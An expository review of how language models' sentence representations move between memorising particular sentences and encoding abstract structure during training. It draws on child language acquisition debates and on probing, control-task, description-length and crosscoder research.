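# Memorisation and abstraction in the sentence representations of language models during training

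## What it means to memorise a sentence or to abstract from it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. While training on a large body of writing, it may store particular sentences, encode structure that many sentences share, or do both. Storing particular sentences is usually called memorisation, and encoding shared structure is usually called abstraction. Linguists and psychologists care how the two develop because they have argued for decades about the same question in children. Engineers and lawyers care because a model that has stored a text may reproduce it. Some researchers examine only a model's output, while others examine the vectors it computes internally for a sentence and track them throughout training.

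### From training text to a vector for a sentence

Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a sentence with tokens w₁ to w_T, the training loss is

loss = − Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

and it falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that in fact come next. After each batch of text an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly so as to lower the loss. One such adjustment is a training step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developers saved at some step. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, for instance, ran their tests on 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, an early and rather small model, spread over 400,000 steps.

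The formula has no term that favours either memorisation or abstraction. A model can lower its loss on "The dog chased the cat" by raising the probability of "cat" after the exact words "The dog chased the", or by raising the probability of nouns in general after "the". The second change also helps with thousands of other sentences, while the first helps only if the same string appears again.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all these models, is a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Through a mechanism called attention, each hidden state draws on those of other tokens, which in most models are only the earlier ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so it computes 60 hidden states for a five-token sentence, each with 768 numbers. Anyone who wants a single vector for the whole sentence (a sentence-level representation)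 has to pick one of these or combine several.

The most common choice for representing a sentence is the hidden state of its last token. In a model where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, no other token can reflect the whole sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) give this reason for using the full stop in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*. But training shapes this hidden state to predict what comes next, which after a full stop is the start of another sentence. Details such as who chased whom may matter little for that prediction.

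Averaging the vectors of all the tokens, or mean pooling, makes the result depend less on any one token, but it includes vectors for early words, which are computed without information from most of the sentence. Take "The cat chased the dog" and "The cat was chased by the dog". In a model that attends only to the current and earlier tokens, the hidden states for "The" and "cat" are identical in the two sentences. This makes the averages more similar, whatever the model has learned about chasing. BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, has a special classification token at the start of its input, and researchers often use its vector to represent the sentence. But BERT's developers trained that token to indicate whether one passage followed another, so it may not sum up a single sentence.

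Comparing vectors also needs some care. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A few hidden units with very large values can dominate it, so Denning and colleagues first standardised each unit using its mean and spread over a large sample of sentences. Their results were qualitatively similar when they averaged over tokens instead of using a single one, though other materials could behave differently.

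### What researchers mean by memorisation

The literature uses "memorise" in at least four senses. In the strictest sense, a model has memorised a sentence verbatim if it can reproduce the sentence word for word because that sentence was in its training text. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the opening of a training text and checking whether its continuation matches. A match shows that the model can reproduce the text, but it is weaker evidence that the model can do so because it was trained on that text. A model that completes "The dog chased the" with "cat" may have stored the sentence, or it may have learned from many other sentences that dogs chase cats.

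A counterfactual measure deals with the "because" directly. Researchers train a number of models, some on text that includes a sentence x and some on text that leaves it out, and compare:

effect of x = mean log p(x) over models that saw x − mean log p(x) over models that did not

If the difference is close to zero, the sentence was predictable anyway. One drawback of this method is that it requires training many models. Another is that training on a sentence can make it more probable even if the model could never recite it. Part of the gain may also come from learning structure. If x is one of very few passives in the text, training on it may teach the model something about passives. So even a clear counterfactual effect does not by itself show that the model stored the words.

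People also speak of memorisation when a model's predictions agree with n-gram statistics, that is, with counts of short word sequences in the training text. A three-word count gives

p(cat | chased the) = count("chased the cat") / count("chased the")

A model that matches such figures has learned local word patterns. It doesn't need categories such as noun or verb to do this, but it also has no record of any one sentence, because the count combines every sentence in which the string occurs.

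The broadest sense of memorisation is item-specific knowledge, which is what a model has learned about one word, phrase or sentence and not about others like it. Its counterpart is class-level knowledge, which applies to a whole category. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) illustrates the two with verbs. A learner has to pick up the quirks of "give", and also has to discover that "give" and "sell" share preferences that distinguish them from verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk". Knowing the quirks of "give" does not require recalling a single sentence, but the different senses of memorisation are easily confused. Jian and Manning cite work on memorisation that was prompted by worries about privacy and copyright, and describe memorisation as the storage of exemplars, meaning particular instances of language. However, they measure how far a model's predictions after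 one verb differ from those after another, and a model could score high on that measure without being able to recite anything.

### What they mean by abstraction

A model abstracts from a sentence when it encodes a category, role or structure in a way that holds even if the particular words change. It might encode syntactic category, so that "dog", "nurse" and "pilot" all count as nouns. It might encode semantic role (also called thematic role), so that whoever chases or thanks counts as the agent and whoever is chased or thanked counts as the patient. It might encode a sentence template, such as article–noun–verb–article–noun, regardless of what happened. Or it might encode the meaning of the event, who did what to whom, in a way that holds even if the template changes.

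The grammatical subject of an English sentence can be either the agent or the patient. The cat is the subject and the agent in "The cat chased the dog", but the subject and the patient in "The cat was chased by the dog". A model could therefore encode subjects well but agents poorly.

Item-specific knowledge can also be mistaken for a code of roles. Denning and colleagues note that common sense is enough to identify who did the kicking in "the ball was kicked by the boy", without any grammar, and that natural text contains few sentences where such shortcuts fail. Suppose a model has learned only that dogs tend to chase cats. It could mark the dog as the agent in every sentence that contains "dog", "cat" and "chased". It would be right about "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog", and would fail only on sentences where the cat does the chasing, such as "The cat chased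 the dog". For this reason Denning and colleagues used reversible sentences, in which either party might plausibly have acted on the other.

### Four sentences compared

The sentences "The dog chased the cat", "The cat chased the dog", "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The cat was chased by the dog" make six pairs. The table gives the similarity of each pair under four simple codes. The code for words is a vector of word counts ("the" counts twice in every sentence), and the similarity of two sentences under this code is the cosine between their vectors.

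| Pair | Exact identity | Words | Syntax | Who did what to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat / The cat chased the dog | different | 1.00 | same | reversed |
| The dog chased the cat / The cat was chased by the dog | different | 0.88 | different | same |
| The cat chased the dog / The cat was chased by the dog | different | 0.88 | different | reversed |
| The dog chased the cat / The nurse thanked the pilot | different | 0.57 | same | another event |
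| The cat chased the dog / The nurse thanked the pilot | different | 0.57 | same | another event |
| The nurse thanked the pilot / The cat was chased by the dog | different | 0.50 | different | another event |

A representation that encodes exact identity places no two sentences close together, and a model that had only memorised each sentence might show this pattern. A representation that encodes words groups the three sentences about the dog and the cat. The sentence about the nurse and the pilot is further away, but its similarity to the others stays above zero because they all contain "the". A representation that encodes syntax groups the three active sentences and leaves out the passive one. A representation that encodes events groups only "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog".

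A real hidden state probably mixes several of these. Suppose, for simplicity, that the similarity of two sentences is w times their word overlap, plus t if they share a template, plus r if they describe the same event. Then "The dog chased the cat" has a similarity of w + t to "The cat chased the dog" and of 0.88w + r to "The cat was chased by the dog". The sentence with the roles swapped is closer whenever t + 0.12w is greater than r. This could mean either that the model doesn't encode roles or that it encodes them with somewhat less weight than syntax. A code of word counts alone gives the same order.

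Comparing the passive with each of the two active sentences looks more promising, because w and t cancel under this formula and the difference between the two scores is exactly r. But "The cat was chased by the dog" and "The cat chased the dog" have their nouns in the same order. If the model also encodes noun position, with weight p, the difference becomes r − p, and the comparison may miss a real code for roles. Each factor the formula omits calls for more sentences with more templates, and no single pair's score can show whether the model encodes roles.

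Denning and colleagues ran essentially this comparison on real models. They wrote 94 active sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each. One turned the sentence into a passive but kept the words and the event. Another swapped the two people but kept the words and the active form. The other two replaced the nouns and the verb with near-synonyms. "The attorney rescued the writer" keeps the event, while "the attorney was rescued by the writer" changes both the roles and the syntax. The researchers then measured how close each variant's representation was to the original's in BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

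In all four models, the swapped sentence was closest to the original, followed by the passive, then the synonym version with the same event and syntax, and finally the version that differed in everything. So "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to "the lawyer saved the author" than "the attorney rescued the writer" was, which suggests that the representations depend heavily on which words a sentence contains. By contrast, about 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be far more similar to the original than the swapped sentence was, and about as similar as the synonym version.

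The models did have some information about roles, but it had little weight in the vectors that researchers usually compare. In a further experiment, the same researchers used twelve sentence structures around verbs of giving, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", so that noun order and the word "by" were not enough to identify the roles in all of them. Classifiers that used the hidden states to predict whether two sentences had the same or opposite roles mostly stayed below 60 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. A classifier that used the weights of a single attention head in BERT (one of the components that pass information between tokens) reached 79 per cent. All four models date from 2018 to 2023, and Denning and colleagues tested them after their initial training on text, with no further training on particular tasks or human preferences, so the result may not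 carry over to larger or later systems.

### Which comes first

Three positions on the order of learning recur in the literature, and two of them came from the study of children, well before language models existed.

Arithmetic provides a well-known modern illustration of the view that learners memorise first. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained on tables of operations such as division modulo a prime number, with part of each table held back as a test. In their best-known example, the network answered the training items almost perfectly within about a thousand steps, but its accuracy on the held-back items was still poor and took close to a million steps to catch up. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) ask explicitly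 about a shift from memorisation to abstraction in sentence representations, and they cite grokking as one precedent. The precedent is loose, because an arithmetic table obeys one exact rule and the network is trained on every item many times, whereas most sentences in a large corpus occur once and follow many partial regularities.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello is the leading advocate of this order for children. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith (2002), in *A tale of two theories*, hold that children first learn concrete pieces of language: single words, whole expressions such as "I-wanna-do-it", and frames with one open slot such as "Where's-the ____". They then build abstract categories from these gradually, piece by piece. Much of the evidence comes from nonce words, invented words that the learner cannot have met before. For example, an experimenter teaches a child "The ball's gaffing"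 and then tries to elicit "He's gaffing the ball". Two-year-olds tend not to produce the second sentence, though they readily put new nouns into new sentences. This early, item-specific knowledge of words and frames is much looser than the stored answers in the arithmetic experiments.

In *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition*, Cynthia Fisher objected to the assumption behind this evidence that anyone with a solid category of verbs would use a new verb in sentence types they had never heard it in. Most English verbs occur in only some constructions, so a cautious child might have the category and still avoid using a new verb in unfamiliar ones. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith answered that they had chosen the kind of verbs that adults use both ways, but conceded that young two-year-olds may have a weak general schema for transitive sentences, strong enough for only some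 tasks.

The opposing view, that abstraction comes first, goes back to Steven Pinker and Lila Gleitman. Pinker held that children have innate abstract syntactic categories and must link them to the language around them. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* restates the problem Gleitman started from. "Chase" and "flee" can describe the same scene, so a child cannot tell from watching it which one a new verb means. Gleitman proposed that children use the structure of the sentence as evidence about the verb, a process called syntactic bootstrapping.

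*Syntactic bootstrapping* (Fisher, Gertner and colleagues, 2010) explains what abstraction requires. A child who learns only that the noun before "kiss" names the kisser has learned nothing about other verbs, while a child who records the same experience as "the noun before the verb names the agent" can apply it to a new verb at once. Toddlers of 21 and 25 months seemed to apply such a rule in the experiments reported in *Learning Words and Rules* (Gertner, Fisher and Eisengart). They saw two videos side by side, one of a girl acting on a boy and one of the reverse. When they heard a sentence like "The girl is kradding the boy!", they looked longer at the video that matched.

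It is unclear how firm that finding is. Donnelly and Kidd (2021), in *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension*, report that a German team found no such preference at 21 months once it removed the practice trials with familiar transitive sentences, but a later study without practice trials did find one. They then tested 92 two-year-olds, where earlier studies had typically tested 30 or fewer. They reasoned that if abstraction comes early, children should fall into two groups, with and without the transitive construction, but if it grows out of stored items, ability should vary by degrees. They found very little sign that the children looked at the correct video more often than chance, and the data did not strongly favour either pattern.

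When applied to language models, the abstraction-first view is no longer tied to innateness. Jian and Manning report that abstraction comes first for some verb classes in GPT-2, but they stress that the model learns its categories from the distribution of words.

The remaining position denies that there are two stores, or two stages, to put in order. Its most radical form is an exemplar model, a learner that keeps instances and handles new cases by their similarity to the old. In a simple version, the support for an interpretation k of a new sentence x is

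support(k) = Σ s(x, xᵢ) over stored sentences with interpretation k / Σ s(x, xᵢ) over all stored sentences

where s is a measure of similarity. Faced with "The fox chased the hen", such a learner finds "The dog chased the cat" and its like, and takes the fox for the chaser. It behaves as if it had a rule about agents, yet it holds only sentences and a way to compare them.

Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, defended this account for the whole of language acquisition. One of his arguments was that no abstraction covers exactly the right cases. A category wide enough to allow both "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" has trouble excluding "John laughed Bill". Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020), in *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, replied with evidence from priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just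 met. Part of the effect depends on repeating the same words and fades quickly, while another part lasts and does not depend on them. They saw no way to explain the lasting part without some level of abstract structure. Another commentary, *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, argued that neural, experimental and computational evidence all counted against Ambridge's account.

In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) conceded that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was something of a false dichotomy. On his revised account, people store what they hear, subject to attention and decay, and re-represent it at several levels of abstraction when they use language. He named the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-3 as simulations of this process, and described traditional categories such as "determiner" as human-readable approximations of what such networks form.

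The idea goes back to the past-tense model of David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986), a network that learned to turn English verbs into their past forms. As Houghton and Kapatsinski describe it, the same connection weights carried both the regular pattern and facts about individual verbs, with no principled line between them. They extend the point to present-day language models. Learning how "give" behaves is in part learning what it shares with "sell" and what separates both from "go", so knowledge of the word already includes knowledge of its class. A researcher can still record the training step at which the model begins to distinguish "give" and "sell" from "go", and the step at which it begins to distinguish them from each other. But if Houghton and Kapatsinski are right, both steps describe a single set of weights at different levels of detail, and their order does not establish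 that the model acquired one kind of knowledge before the other.

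## Reading sentence structure from hidden states with probes

A similarity score mixes everything that two vectors encode, so comparing "The dog chased the cat" with its variants could not isolate a code for roles. A probe tests for one property at a time. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state, or a vector for a whole sentence, and predicts a label such as "plural subject". If it labels new sentences correctly, the vectors must contain information about that property. Researchers disagree about how much more a good score shows, and their disagreement has led to several refinements of the method.

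### From a property to a curve

Suppose researchers want to know when a model begins to encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They collect several thousand sentences, label each one, and set some aside as a test. They load a checkpoint, run every sentence through it and save one vector per sentence, for example the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then train a classifier on the vectors of the remaining sentences. The simplest kind is linear:

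p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the vector, A and b hold the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two labels, training this probe amounts to finding one direction that separates singular from plural sentences. The researchers measure the probe's accuracy on the test sentences, then repeat the process at the next checkpoint. They plot accuracy against training steps and define the onset as the first step at which the curve passes some threshold, such as 80 per cent.

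Every checkpoint needs a new probe, because the direction the probe relies on may change as the weights do. A curve of probe accuracy over training therefore compares many different classifiers, and small movements in it may be noise. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give an example from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. With one random seed, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.48 per cent on the first layer and 97.31 on the second. With another seed it scored 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the order. They also cite Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, who argued that such classifiers are unsuited to studying how a network learns.

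### Surface content and structure

The choice of property matters as much as the choice of classifier. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, designed ten probing tasks for sentence vectors and released them with the SentEval evaluation toolkit. Two tasks test for surface content, namely sentence length and which of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains. Others test for structure, such as the depth of the parse tree or the sequence of main phrases. A third group also draws on meaning, with tasks such as identifying the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, and whether a word has been replaced with an odd one. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

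The table gives some of their accuracies, in per cent. The averaged word vectors ignore word order. The other two columns come from the same recurrent network, once with random weights and once after training on English–French translation. Both versions used word vectors pretrained on a large body of text.

| Property | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Translation network |
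|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Odd word present | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training on translation made tree depth easier to predict and particular words much harder, which looks like abstraction. But the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one on several tasks, and equally well on the odd-word task. Without the untrained scores, a reader might credit all 73.2 per cent to learning. Untrained networks are therefore a standard control, although a small gap between trained and untrained scores doesn't prove that the network learned nothing from training. Random weights may keep the words so accessible that the probe can work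 out the answer from them, while a trained network may reach the same score in another way.

The tense task has another control. The target verb forms in the test sentences are never targets in the training sentences, so a probe can't just learn that "lied" means past. Yet the averaged vectors still reached 89.1 per cent. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the redundancy of ordinary text. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense among all the verbs, so a probe can usually get the right answer from the other verbs. Using different target words for training and testing doesn't remove cues from the rest of the sentence.

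The same researchers also probed after each pass through the training data, an early example of tracking probe accuracy over training. Most curves flattened early, while translation quality kept improving. Accuracy on sentence length fell, while accuracy on word content kept rising but still ended far below the untrained network's. Presumably word-content accuracy had dropped sharply during the first pass and then partly recovered. If so, a study with few early checkpoints would have shown only the rise.

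### When the probe memorises

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. To label parts of speech, it could learn which word each vector represents and memorise that word's label, such as noun for "dog" and verb for "walk". Its accuracy would then show only that the vectors identify words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition throughout, and "walk" as an adjective. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by storing a tag for each word. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and called the difference selectivity:

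selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, the probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 80.6 on the random ones. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

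Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to use, and that probes there rely on it. On an untrained network with the same word vectors as input, the probe's accuracy was 96.3 per cent and its selectivity 20.6. Accuracy would therefore have risen by less than a point over the whole of training.

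Several recent works still use selectivity to assess probes. One of them, the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong for sentence structure. Word vectors already group nouns with nouns, so a probe can have high selectivity while using only knowledge of word classes and nothing about how the sentence fits together. At ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, Voita and Titov's probe still tagged 93.7 per cent of words with the correct part of speech.

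*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. By selectivity it would rank as the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Since vectors carry word identity, accuracy on random tags depends partly on how easily the probe can extract it from a given set of vectors.

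Random-label controls are also harder to design for sentence vectors, because words recur in the test set but whole sentences rarely do. If every sentence gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new sentences, and the control score stays at chance however much the probe has memorised. Researchers therefore have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, perhaps the main verb. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position, in a study of reasoning steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Controls like these rule out only the shortcut they were designed to test, which here is position.

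### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov measured probes by description length instead of accuracy. Description length is the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and rises to one bit when it gives the correct label a probability of one half.

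At the start, though, they have no trained probe to share. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any prediction. Both people train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ the size of the first block, and pᵢ the probe trained on all blocks up to i. The code is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, but long if it must learn a list of words one by one, even if its final accuracy is high.

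On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 515, though the probe's accuracies were closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. The difference between the two measures was clearer at the lowest layer, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones took 173.

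Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. Encoding the semantic role labels took 381 kilobits with word vectors alone, 365 with random layers on top of them, and 212 with the trained first layer. The random layers saved 16 kilobits and the trained layer saved 169. Accuracy makes the random layers look more useful, since it rose from 81.1 per cent with word vectors to 84.4 with random layers and 91.9 with the trained layer. The description-length results were also stable across ten probe settings for part-of-speech tagging.

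A short code still doesn't reveal why the labels were easy, since the meanings of the words alone may give the roles away.

### Invented words

Invented words remove much of that help from meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form. The parse trees of the original sentences were known. They trained probes on normal sentences, then tested whether the probes could predict which words a parse tree connects in the altered ones, which they called Jabberwocky sentences.

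Simple guesses do well on this task. In "The dog chased the cat", the tree connects the first "the" to "dog", "dog" to "chased", "cat" to "chased" and the second "the" to "cat". Connecting each word to the next gets three of these four links right. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell included this baseline, and another that always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. Neither baseline uses the words themselves, so invented words can't lower their scores.

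Scores fell with both kinds of probe. With the first, the share of correct links dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), though BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of plain word vectors. With the second, which predicts how many links separate each pair of words, BERT's lead over the typical-tree baseline shrank by 53 per cent and RoBERTa's by 77 per cent, while GPT-2 fell just below the baseline that links neighbouring words.

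The fall shows that the probes had used cues from meaning, but it doesn't show that the models lack syntax. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, a probe trained on normal sentences can be expected to use meaning. A fairer test would also train it on invented words, but they had too few to do this. The models may also handle odd strings of word pieces poorly for reasons unrelated to grammar. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the models encode syntax, because the trees in this task have no directions or labels and a five-word sentence allows only 125 of them. Behavioural tests with invented words use the model's predictions instead of a probe, which avoids some of these problems but introduces others.

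### Every sentence has its own vector

All these controls assume that word identity is available to the probe. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives this assumption much stronger support. It proves that, in a transformer whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, two different inputs have probability zero, over the random choice of starting weights, of giving the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

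The proof begins with any two different inputs, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, which roughly means perfectly smooth. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the two states differ, which is enough to show that random starting weights avoid a collision with probability one. They then show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so this still holds after any finite number of steps. The guarantee assumes smooth activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1, and someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance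 by giving two words identical vectors.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the researchers also looked directly for collisions, where different texts produce the same hidden state. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 texts in each model and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its hidden states. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. On 100 inputs of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small.

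That algorithm needs the hidden states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last one is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes a similar gap between theory and practice. Transformer layers are not invertible for arbitrary vectors, and the paper counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a workable inverse.

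Injectivity holds for sentences that were not in the training text as well as those that were, and even for a network with random weights. A vector that uniquely identifies "The dog chased the cat" is therefore no evidence that the model has memorised the sentence, because verbatim memorisation concerns what the weights retain when the text is no longer present. Nikolaou and colleagues, discussing privacy law, also distinguish training data held in weights from text that a user has just entered.

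### Ease of access

If each sentence has its own vector, anything that follows from the words of a sentence also follows from the vector. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, for any label y

I(y ; vector of s) = I(y ; s)

If hidden states encode a sentence without loss, the information they contain about its structure stays the same throughout training. A probe with unlimited data and capacity would then score as well on a random network as on a finished model, and its curve over training would be flat. Real curves rise because real probes are small and see limited data, so they measure how easily a simple classifier can extract a property. Hewitt and Liang noted in 2019 that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding.

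A representation can be abstract and still contain every word of the sentence. Consider two imaginary models whose vectors both spell out the words, but the first model's vectors also include a number that is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. A linear probe trained to tell singular from plural subjects in sentences about dogs and nurses will also work for pilots in the first model, whereas in the second it has to learn each noun separately. The first model is more abstract because different words share a direction.

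Some results suggest that language models can represent sentence structure separately from particular words. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that a single direction encodes subject number in both English and Spanish, which share few word forms. *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (2020) describes a learned transformation of ELMo's vectors that removes much of the information about particular words, so that words with nearby vectors tend to have the same grammatical function. In ELMo, structure and wording were separable only after this transformation.

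A probe may also read a property that plays no part in the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) did this for subject-verb agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. In multilingual models that predict the next token, the units that affected agreement overlapped significantly across languages, but they found no such overlap in models trained to fill in masked words. They also found two distinct sets of units, depending on whether other words came between subject and verb, which a single abstract rule of agreement would not require.

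### Shared structure or separate cues

Vivi Nastase and Paola Merlo have studied whether a single sentence vector holds structure that several tasks can use. For *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024), they built 14,336 artificial sentences from 14 patterns of noun, verb and prepositional phrases. Because the patterns were known and the words varied, they could look for where the vector encodes information about phrases. They found this information in particular regions rather than spread over the whole vector.

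A pattern that a probe finds in a sentence vector may not be usable for other tasks. In *Exploring Italian sentence embeddings properties through multi-tasking* (2024), Nastase, Merlo and two co-authors trained a system on several grammatical puzzles at once, all of which called for the same phrase structure. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) presents this family of puzzles as a framework for testing linguistic competence. The tasks relied on cues encoded in different ways, although they should have shared a general code for phrases if the vectors held one. The researchers therefore doubted that the vectors contain abstract notions such as constituents or thematic roles. However, their system might have missed a code that another system would find.

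How a sentence vector is made seems to matter less than cosine similarity suggests. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reports that an average over tokens and the vector of BERT's special token have low cosine similarity but encode the pattern of phrases in the same way. Low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they encode different structure.

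### What happens during training

Earlier studies of training found that syntax becomes accessible early. Leo Liu and colleagues probed RoBERTa at successive checkpoints in *Probing Across Time* (2021) and reported that it acquired linguistic knowledge quickly, while facts and common sense came more slowly. Max Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, in *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), compared the directions that probes use as well as their accuracy. They placed the rapid growth of syntactic knowledge at around 0.5 per cent of full training. (Aljaafari and colleagues' TRACE also uses probes over training, but on small models and artificial sentences.)

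Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to follow individual features across checkpoints, which separate probes do not allow. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion weights and many public checkpoints. To choose the checkpoints, they tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy rose from near chance, about 50 per cent, after 128 million tokens of training text to above 90 per cent after 4 billion. A probe could not have inflated these scores, because they come from the model's own predictions. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learns agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across an intervening clause.

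They then trained crosscoders, networks that describe the hidden states of several checkpoints with one common list of features. If x_c is a token's hidden state at checkpoint c, then

f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b), summed over checkpoints

x̂_c = V_c f + d_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes each reconstruction x̂_c towards the true state x_c and keeps most features in f at zero. Because all checkpoints share f, we can compare the same feature at different points in training. To find the features that matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if they set a feature to zero. They then divided the size of that effect at each checkpoint by its total over three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some features in Pythia-1B.

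| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", often the singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

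Bayazit and colleagues see a progression from detectors of particular tokens to more abstract grammatical features, which continues after accuracy has levelled off. Their examples broadly fit this and are some of the more direct evidence that models learn item-specific knowledge first. But the detectors for "man" and "woman" lose nearly all their importance at 4 billion tokens and regain some by the end of training, so the general features did not simply replace the specific ones. Detecting "-ans" is also very different from storing a whole sentence.

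The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them most, which they acknowledge involves judgement. They also say that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the change. They saw a related development in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, where an early feature for main verbs worked only in English, and by the end of training more features worked in several languages. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation and brackets.

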